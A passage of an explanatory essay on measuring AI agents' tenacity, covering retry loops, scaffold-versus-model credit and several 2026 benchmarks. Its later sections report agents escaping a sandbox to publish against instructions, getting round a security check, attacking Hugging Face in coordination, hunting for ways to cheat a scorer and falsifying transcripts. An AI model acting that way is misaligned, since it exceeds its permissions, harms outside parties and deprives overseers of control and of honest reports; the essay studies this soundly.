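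Other results favour the models slightly. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through most of the procedures, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

Most participants kept attending, averaging 37 of the 39 sessions, although 25 dropped out or missed too many. "Unlimited attempts" allowed fewer tries than it would for software, because some procedures take days and the trial ended after eight weeks. Heavier use of the models did not predict success on the cell-growing task, the only one with enough successes to check, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. A novice can also keep asking for weeks without making progress. In another task, models frequently gave wrong answers about which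 materials to use, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to notice a bad answer or ask the right next question.

It is unclear how far this applies to a determined attacker. The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, a weaker motive than some attackers have. But they also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, especially if people build better tools around newer models.

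### A thousand people who each try once

If 77 people each have a 5.2% chance of success, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 98% chance that at least one of them succeeds, even if none of them is tenacious. The same calculation applies when a developer forecasts rare behaviour across a whole deployment, because a thousand users who each make one request can resemble one user who makes a thousand.

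One user making 100 attempts is exactly equivalent to 100 users making one attempt each only if every attempt has the same chance of success and none affects another. Suppose half of all users phrase a request in a way that works 2% of the time, and the other half in a way that never works. A user picked at random who makes 100 attempts with the same wording has a 43% chance of success. If 100 users try once each, and 50 of them use the wording that can work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The crowd does better because it tries both wordings, while the single user repeats one. If the model cannot do the task under any wording, the crowd fails too.

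A single user has the advantage on long tasks, because separate users do not build on each other's work. If 2,000 strangers had run one session each, each would have produced only the beginning of Carlini's compiler, and they would not have learned from each other's mistakes unless they compared notes. If one person in a crowd does get a correct result, that person may not recognise it or may have no use for it.

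Limits on attempts per account also work less well when the attempts are spread over many accounts. A cash machine's three-try limit stops nearly every lone thief guessing a PIN. But if a thousand thieves each have a different stolen card, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them gets in, even though no card has had more than three attempts. A company that watches for a single account making thousands of requests could miss the same number spread over thousands of accounts.

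## How tenacious are current models by themselves?

In the date-program example, the model stops after one failed edit, and a loop or a person has to prompt any further attempts. Many real models give up about as easily on unfamiliar tasks. Others continue until they run out of steps. In 2026, OpenAI paused its own staff's access to a model that often kept trying when it met restrictions.

### Retrying a step and staying with the task

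*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in a simulated computer system whose 28 commands had meaningless names, such as `fn_efc8`. The models had to find out what each command did by trying it. Each episode had five tasks, such as finding a corrupted log file. A model could take up to 100 actions per task and could end the episode at any point. In one condition, 15% of valid calls returned a timeout at random, so the sensible response was to repeat the call.

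The first two columns below give the share of timed-out calls that a model repeated. The last column gives the share of failed episodes that the model itself ended, across all conditions with scrambled names. In most of the other failed episodes, the model ran out of actions.

| Model | Repeated the call at once | Repeated it at some point | Quit, as a share of failed episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
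| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 79% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 59% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 33% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 17% | 43% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% | 21% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 retried most of its timed-out calls but quit in every episode it failed. Gemini 3.5 Flash retried fewer than a fifth of its timed-out calls but never quit. Retrying a step is therefore different from persisting with a task, and a tester who measured only one would rank these two models in the wrong order on the other.

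Differences in ability complicate the comparison. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. GPT-5.4 completed every episode when the commands had their ordinary names, so it gave up when it was confused. A model that is never confused has no reason to quit. The samples are also small, with 20 episodes per condition. Sonnet 5 failed only 26 episodes in total, so its 2.5% seems to come from a single episode.

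Quitting also depended on reasoning effort, a setting the caller controls that determines how much a model works through in text before it acts. When some of the scrambled names changed between tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro quit 18 of 20 episodes at low effort but completed 18 of 20 at high effort. In the same condition, Sonnet 5 at low effort failed eight episodes and ran out of actions in all eight. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same trained network at both settings, so there is no single answer to how easily it gives up.

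Models that stayed with the task often searched badly. Each change of names moved seven commands round a ring. Suppose the agent calls the name it has on record for "list files" and gets "check network" instead. It should then call the old name of "check network", see what that does now, and continue in this way until "list files" turns up. This takes at most six extra calls, and the expected cost is 4.25 per task because some tasks need none of the moved commands. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 extra actions per task and Sonnet 5 about 32. Sonnet 5 made the right next call in the chain 14% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. (The comparison is a little harsh, since neither model had identified every command before the names first changed.)

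### Having something new to try

A model may also decline to retry because it has no better idea than last time. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing*, Wu and You (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs that draw 668 Chinese characters and character components, and a person graded the drawings. In four of the five versions of the system, a second agent on the same model read the grades, kept notes and chose which failed drawings to retry. Wu and You set no limit on retries per drawing, but the agent had to justify each one by saying that a later character needed the drawing or that it had a specific new insight into the failure.

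| What the agents had to work with | Failures retried | Retried drawings that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 45 of 418 (10.8%) | 26.7% |
| Notes and reusable drawing code | 56 of 430 (13.0%) | 10.7% |
| Notes, a grid notation for strokes, and the position of each stroke | 87 of 336 (25.9%) | 37.9% |
| Notes, reusable drawing code, and the position of each stroke | 107 of 309 (34.6%) | 25.2% |

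The two versions with reusable code differ only in whether the agents received the stroke positions. When they did, the share of failures retried rose from 13% to 35%. The most likely explanation is that better information gave the second agent more grounds for a retry, much as expert users of Claude Code abandon fewer troubled sessions than novices do.

The rules discouraged retrying without a reason, so these figures don't show that Opus 4.7 generally gives up on four failures out of five. A plain loop would also have retried the other 1,198 failures, and some of those retries would probably have worked. But the agent presumably chose the more promising failures to retry, and even those retries raised the final success rate by only one to five percentage points.

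In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues proposed that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success on long tasks. They tried to measure these qualities directly with short artificial tests. A simple test of adaptability had the strongest reported correlation, 0.95, with scores on SWE-bench, the benchmark of real software bugs. Three other tests correlated above 0.8. But strong models tend to do well on most tests, so these correlations can't establish that changing the approach matters more than persisting.

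### Ability that a model leaves unused

To separate unwillingness from inability, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model did with what it could have done using skills it had already shown. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

A model scores 1 if it uses all its ability, even if it is bad at the task, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

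In one test by Everitt and colleagues, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it wanted, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks with the tallest estimated heights. Its average tower height was the achievable score. If random pairs averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder 18 cm and the model 17 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be two thirds, because it gained 2 of the achievable 3 cm over random choice.

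Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of 1. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when a system prompt told it to "really go for it", though still not as good as its measuring skill allowed. It built worse ones when the prompt said its answer didn't matter.

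Another test was closer to tenacity in the sense used here. The model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that rebuilt more also had higher goal-directedness scores, except for the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues take this kind of consistency as a sign that goal-directedness belongs to the model rather than to the task. They used no scaffolds beyond a simple interface, so the result is cleaner but is weak evidence of how the same models behave inside a scaffold.

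Their method counts measurements, so it cannot distinguish diligence from getting stuck repeating the same measurement, as some of the weaker models did. Any count of retries has the same problem.

### Training a model to continue

Developers can train a model to do what a retry loop would otherwise do for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the results, and training adjusts the network to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely.

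Suppose the date-program model meets its failing test in 1,000 training runs. In 800 it writes a closing message and scores 0. In the other 200 it tries another edit, and 60 of those runs end with all tests passing and score 1. Continuing earns 0.3 on average and stopping earns nothing, so the training makes another edit more likely the next time a test fails. In the simplest version of the method, the push on the log-odds of continuing is proportional to

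*q*(1 − *q*)(*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *q* is the current probability of continuing, *r*₁ the average score for continuing and *r*₀ the average score for stopping. A model that never continues gives the training nothing to reinforce. If a clear report of failure earned 0.4, the last bracket would be negative and the same procedure would teach the model to stop.

If continuing and stopping both score 0 on an impossible task, training favors neither. A model that has learned to continue on solvable tasks may therefore also continue on impossible ones, unless the developer penalizes extra steps or rewards admitting defeat. A grader that checks only the result will also reward a forbidden method as much as a permitted one.

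After such training, the model doesn't need a loop to restart it. Everitt and colleagues expected developers to have plenty of incentive to train for this.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was "trained for long-running tasks" and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI doesn't specify the training method, so reinforcement learning is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the model's persistence.

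### A model that kept trying

According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment where an agent works. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way out. In one internal test, OpenAI asked it to improve the training of a small language model and post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them to a public GitHub page. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and published its work. Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission.

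This is the clearest comparison a developer has given between a model that stops and one that keeps going, but it doesn't separate persistence from skill. OpenAI writes that the earlier models were less persistent and also that they did not find a weakness. A model that has found no weakness has less reason to continue. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same scaffold or as much time.

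In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security check blocked its first attempt, and it got around the check and wrote in its comments that this was the purpose.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training the new model to retain them kept its behaviour acceptable for longer. Perrier and Bennett's worry about a goal that outlasts its constraints seems to apply here, since a model that loses the instruction "only to Slack" but retains the goal of publishing will persist at the wrong task. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

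OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, some commands had hung, and the model tried to shut down every process it could on the machine, but the attempt timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

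### The attack on Hugging Face

About a week before OpenAI published that post, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reconstructs the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members to OpenAI, together with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

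On 8 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 ended up on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked.

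Some of this behaviour began with single agents. Agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task, and they kept looking when they could have reported that it had no solution. One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July, about five hours after agents had set up a different one. Agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent judged the activity malicious and took no part, according to a passage of the report quoted by a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, an online posting of the report. The GitHub case also shows that a single run of a persistent model could get past a restriction without help.

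The number of runs also mattered. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% of them were on the message board. Something that only one agent in a thousand would do should still happen about 20 times in 20,000 runs, and one working board was enough for every agent that found it.

Once the board existed, agents could build on each other's failures. Dozens or hundreds worked on shared projects, and some risked failing their own task to test something for the group. METR finds that they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. The system had no built-in orchestrator, but one agent became the chief organiser and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

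OpenAI's set-up supplied the rest. The impossible tasks were accidental, since it is hard to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited, but they gave hundreds of agents the same problem. Shared infrastructure let agents notice each other, and OpenAI added new participants by launching more batches on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran under reduced safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

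The agents were also mistaken about the obstacle. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. They didn't use it because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented that check, so the cheat would have worked, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get round a check that didn't exist. The activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

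METR's counts are approximate. The investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained entries that the agents themselves had falsified.

It is harder to judge how much of the tenacity came from the persistent model. OpenAI says this model primarily drove the incident, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so scale alone would not explain its leading role. Its training or the number of agents that ran on each model might. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than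 two months earlier, and that alignment had failed as much as security.

That timing suggests that the message board spread a tendency the models already had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced such behaviour. The findings would help settle whether the tendency came from training.

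### Where models still stop early

Ten of the 15 models that Toh and colleagues tested quit in more than 80% of the episodes they failed. They include GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and all the Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models in the test. When commands had ordinary names, the same ten completed between 60% and 100% of episodes, so they tend to quit when they don't understand the system they're working in.

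Long, repetitive jobs cause a different kind of trouble. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, asked agents to find a set number of items in software projects, from 10 to 100, and counted only distinct, correct ones. They compared three scaffolds, which they call controllers:

| Controller | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the model stop when it wants | 3% of tasks completed | 31% |
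| Refuses to let it stop before the target | 8% | 47% |
| Also tracks what it has submitted and searched | 72% | 69% |

A simple retry loop, which only prevents the model from stopping, helped GPT-5.4 noticeably. It hardly helped GPT-4.1-mini, because 87% of that model's submissions under this controller were duplicates. The older model needed help keeping track of its submissions more than it needed prompting to continue. In a harder version, where each item required a small check or edit, neither model completed any tasks under either of the first two controllers.

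Commercial agents did better on the search tasks but still struggled with the largest ones. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of the nine 100-item tasks, and adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help. Nine tasks are too few to give a precise rate. Cai and colleagues list stopping early and repeating finished work among the causes of failure.

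Newer models leave long tasks unfinished too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 models with the same scaffold. The best, GPT-6 Astra, solved 37 of 77 tasks. Across all the models, 192 of 1,145 runs passed. The paper's conclusion lists sustaining productive work as part of the difficulty, but a pass rate cannot show whether Astra stopped early on the other 40 tasks, lost track of its progress, or was still trying when its time ran out.

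## How can the model's share be separated from the system's?

To find out how much of an agent's success is due to its model, a tester can change the model and the scaffold one at a time. A crossed experiment does this systematically by running each of several models in each of several scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same budget. The tester repeats every combination to see how much the results vary by chance.

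A comparison can't separate the model's effect from the scaffold's if both change. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that when two coding agents run on different models, a difference in how they work could come from the model or the scaffold. Comparisons across Carlini's series of compilers may have this weakness.

The smallest crossed experiment tests two models with each of two scaffolds. *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026) compared two methods of repairing programs for accelerator chips, using a Qwen model and a Kimi model with each. Its debugging agent beat the other method by 22.2 percentage points with Qwen and 18.5 with Kimi. Kimi beat Qwen by 11.1 points with the debugging agent and 14.8 with the other method. The gains hardly depend on the combination, so it is reasonable to say that the better method added about 20 points and the better model about 13, though most cases don't separate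 this cleanly.

### Dividing 65 points

Suppose a weak model and a strong model attempt the same tasks, alone and in a retry loop:

| | Alone | In the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 5% | 40% |
| Strong model | 50% | 70% |

The strong model in the loop succeeds 65 points more often than the weak model alone. If the tester switches to the strong model first, success rises by 45 points, and adding the loop contributes the other 20. If the tester adds the loop first, it contributes 35 points and the strong model 30. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members, averages over both orders:

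Model: ½ × [(50 − 5) + (70 − 40)] = 37.5 points

Loop: ½ × [(40 − 5) + (70 − 50)] = 27.5 points

These credits add up to 65 points, but that doesn't make them the true shares. Starting from the weak model alone, switching to the strong model adds 45 points and adding the loop adds 35, for a sum of 80. Making both changes adds only 65, so 15 points overlap. In effect, either change alone would have produced those successes, and the four results don't determine how to divide the credit for them. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally, which is fair but arbitrary.

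The loop would add 35 points for a developer using the weak model and 20 for one using the strong model, so neither would see the average gain of 27.5.

The split also depends on the starting point. If the comparison starts from no model at all, a loop alone solves nothing, the strong model alone solves 50%, and the two together solve 70%. The same averaging now gives the model 60 points and the loop 10, so the loop's share of the credit falls from 42% to 14%. Both calculations are correct. One explains why the looped strong model beats the weak model, and the other explains why it beats an empty computer. (A scaffold without a model isn't always worthless. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) fixes one harness for a planning agent and asks how much its other layers achieve before a language model is needed.)

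With more than four results, researchers usually report shares of variance. They treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + chance

The interaction is the difference between a pairing's actual result and the result expected from the separate effects of its model and scaffold. In the invented case, the overall average is 41.25%. The two models average 18.75 points above and below it, the two scaffolds average 13.75 points above and below it, and the interaction moves each result by 3.75 points. The method squares these numbers, which attributes 63% of the variance to the model, 34% to the scaffold and 3% to the interaction. Squaring gives more weight to larger effects, so the model's share is higher than the 58% it gets from the Shapley value, even though the data are the same and contain no measurement error.

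An interaction need not mean that the loop suits one model better. Ten independent attempts with a perfect verifier would raise the weak model from 5% to 40%, as in the table, but would raise the strong one from 50% to 99.9%. The strong model in this invented example reaches only 70%, presumably because it can't solve the remaining tasks however often it tries. The same loop could help the strong model more on a different set of tasks.

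### Crossed experiments with real agents

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as finding a fact in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial through hospital websites. Each pairing attempted every task three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for the remaining 18%.

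On the patient histories, however, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variance. The choice of model still mattered more than the choice of harness across all five models, but it mattered less among the three models in the main results. The harnesses and tasks were the same in both comparisons, so the model's share of the variance depends on how much the chosen models differ.

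*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs on scientific tasks. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The scaffold's share was probably so low because the study compared only two scaffolds, both fairly plain loops of tool calls, while its three models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that add hundreds of attempts or a better verifier.

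Ríos-García and colleagues also tried more drastic support by putting steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's input. One or two steps were enough to improve results in routine work, such as predicting properties with machine learning, but on the harder problems agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, compared 21 pairings of models and scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. Their pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%:

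| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29% | 31% | 29% |

Switching the scaffold more than doubled Gemini's pass rate but changed Qwen's by only two points. The model accounts for about a third of the variance in these 21 figures, and the scaffold for a little over a quarter. The remaining 40% comes from chance and the interaction between model and scaffold, which can't be separated with only one run per task.

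*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant questions. The results went against its preregistered prediction that strong models would need less help from a scaffold, as in the invented case. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model tested, had the largest difference between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. The 28-point figure leaves out attempts affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures halves it. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, so not all of the difference is due to how the scaffolds organised the work.

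### Claude Code helps a great deal, or not at all

In February 2026, METR tested whether the coding scaffolds sold by AI companies outperform its own default ones. It measured time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

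METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. It used a bootstrap, which resamples the results at random many times and repeats the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

The transcripts suggest that stopping early was part of the problem. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with a report offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, rated its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR thinks that extra prompting against giving up early, along with other small changes, could have improved both scaffolds moderately. Users of these scaffolds usually check in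 on the agent, but METR's agents worked alone.

Two months earlier, the same model and scaffold had produced a very different result. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* is a post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models under common scaffolds. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team had tested Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, before Carlini told them that Claude Code did much better:

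| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

The team then checked the failures by hand. It accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks that the grader had marked wrong and dropped one task that had become impossible. This raised the score from 78% to 95% without any change to the model or the scaffold.

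Moving from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent to Opus 4.5 in Claude Code raises the score by 27 points, and by Shapley value the model and the scaffold each get about half the credit. This split is odd because either change alone would have lowered the score by about nine points.

METR and the HAL team mainly disagree because they compared Claude Code with different scaffolds. The HAL team's CORE-Agent seems to have been a poor match for Opus 4.5. The team suggests that its detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one, or that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code. METR's preliminary tests suggested that ReAct was the better of its two default scaffolds for Opus 4.5 and Triframe the better one for GPT-5, so it compared Claude Code and Codex with stronger baselines. The tasks also differed, and a scaffold can help with one kind of work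 and hinder another. A scaffold's effect on safety scores also varies by benchmark. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the interaction between scaffold and benchmark explained about three times as much variance as the scaffold's average effect.

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict METR's conclusion. Using HAL's data on 18 models, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance (accuracy at a given price) than models did. In the most extreme cases, a different scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

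Their calculation started with price and benchmark, which together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. They then added the identity of either the model or the scaffold, and adding the scaffold improved the explanation more. This answers a different question from METR's. If a stronger model costs more, price already accounts for some of its advantage before the model's identity is added. The same applies to a scaffold that succeeds by making many attempts, since each attempt costs money. Holding price fixed therefore leaves out part of the benefit of retrying.

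Most of the scaffolds in HAL's data also ran on only one benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that such data can't separate a scaffold's general effect from its effect on that benchmark, unless other scaffolds in the data span several benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on their general-purpose baseline scaffold, and that many scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. The specialised scaffolds also didn't help every model. On GAIA, two randomly chosen models had only a 58% chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed.

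### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

One recent case involves memory more than retrying. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple visual games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in its Provider Adapter harness, which was also cheaper to run.

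The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it grows long. The difference was even larger at low reasoning effort, where the model scored 17.5% in the Standard harness and 98.0% in the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize says the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with features its developer designed for it.

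Crediting the model with the harness's contribution can make progress between models look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

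OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how losing memory between moves affected GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but the explanation is plausible, because an agent that can't remember why it made a move will have trouble learning from the result.

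### Success is not tenacity

All of these comparisons measure success, but an agent can succeed on its first attempt without any tenacity, or fail after twenty sensible attempts. A scaffold's share of the variance in scores therefore does not measure its share of the tenacity.

Wang and colleagues partly separated the model's share from the harness's by switching off one part of the harness at a time. One part showed the model a plan at every turn, with the finished and unfinished steps marked. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B's median run on the hospital-website tasks fell from 176.5 turns to 63, and its success rate fell by 18 percentage points. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on the same tasks didn't clearly change. The visible plan apparently kept GPT-OSS-120B going, though we can't tell from the number of turns whether the model was doing useful work or repeating itself.

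Planning doesn't always help, even as part of a larger scaffold. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components with an 8-billion-parameter model and calculated each component's Shapley value. On average, planning lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on questions that require several facts and by 5.7 points on school mathematics. A model has little opportunity to lose track of unfinished work on short questions like these.

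Wang and colleagues also found that harnesses usually differed more in how often the agent produced an answer than in how good the answers were. A missing answer can mean that the agent ran out of time rather than gave up. In one harness, more than half of Qwen's runs on clinical calculations were still going at the one-hour limit and so produced no answer.

Zhao and colleagues examined what agents did in 1,184 failed command-line runs after the point where they went wrong and never recovered. The agent gave up at once in 18% of the runs, kept repairing the wrong problem in 24%, and repeated nearly the same approach in 15%. In most of the rest, it ran checks that could no longer help or claimed success with invented evidence. These categories describe tenacity much better than a pass rate does, but the percentages pool all 21 model-scaffold pairings, so they can't show whether the model or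 the scaffold kept an agent going.

### A test that would measure it

A test of tenacity needs tasks the model can do but cannot finish on the first try. Cai and colleagues met part of this requirement by choosing small, checkable units of work, so that failure to finish would not simply mean the work was too hard. They also took the result from the verifier's record and ignored the agent's claims.

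The tester could also control the failures. Suppose each task has six routes to the goal, and the tester has checked that the model can carry out each one when told to. The software then blocks the first three routes the agent tries. A strong model can't avoid failure by choosing well, so every agent that keeps changing its approach meets at least three obstacles. The software should block all six routes on some tasks, because otherwise the test would reward an agent that never stops.

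Each model would attempt these tasks with the retry loop off and with it on, using the same tools, instructions and spending limit. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) warns that a harness can change guidance, spending, constraints and opportunities for repair all at once, and any of these can affect success. If the loop also added a hint or a larger budget, the tester couldn't attribute the difference to restarting.

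A further condition could give the model separate fresh attempts with the same total budget, to show whether a loop that carries information forward does more than repetition. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in which models had to reconstruct a hidden game-playing program by watching it play. GPT-5's average error was 0.16 when it revised one answer over several rounds and 0.23 when it chose among five separate attempts. For GPT-5.4-mini, the errors were 0.23 and 0.28. But the revising agents also saw new games in each round, so some of the gain came from extra information.

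The main measure would be the number of distinct approaches an agent tries after its first failure. With the routes listed in advance, a reworded version of a blocked attempt counts as a repeat, and only a new route counts as a change of means. Suppose two models gave these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| New routes tried after the first failure, loop off | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| New routes tried after the first failure, loop on | 0.7 | 3.5 |
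| Total further attempts, loop on | 20 | 20 |

The loop gives both systems 20 further attempts. Model A mostly repeats what it has already tried, while Model B tries two more routes. A tester who counted only retries would call the two systems equally tenacious.

The other measure would be time to abandonment, the number of actions between the first failure and the point where the agent stops with the task unfinished. Runs that reach the goal or exhaust the budget will have no abandonment time, but leaving them out would make the agent look more inclined to quit than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, handles this by counting each run only for as long as it could have quit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) already applies the method to the timing of agents' failures.

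For example, suppose 100 runs reach a first failure and 40 stop there. Another 10 then run out of budget, and 15 of the remaining 50 stop after a second failure. The chance of stopping is 40% after the first failure and 30% after the second. An agent with enough budget would therefore have a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of still working after two failures.

When a retry loop is running, the tester needs to time the whole system and each model session separately. The loop's author decides when the system stops, so the system's total running time doesn't measure the model's persistence. The model still ends individual sessions, but the loop hides this by starting another. Recording when each session ends would show whether the model gives up as quickly as it does without the loop, or works longer when it can read notes from earlier sessions.

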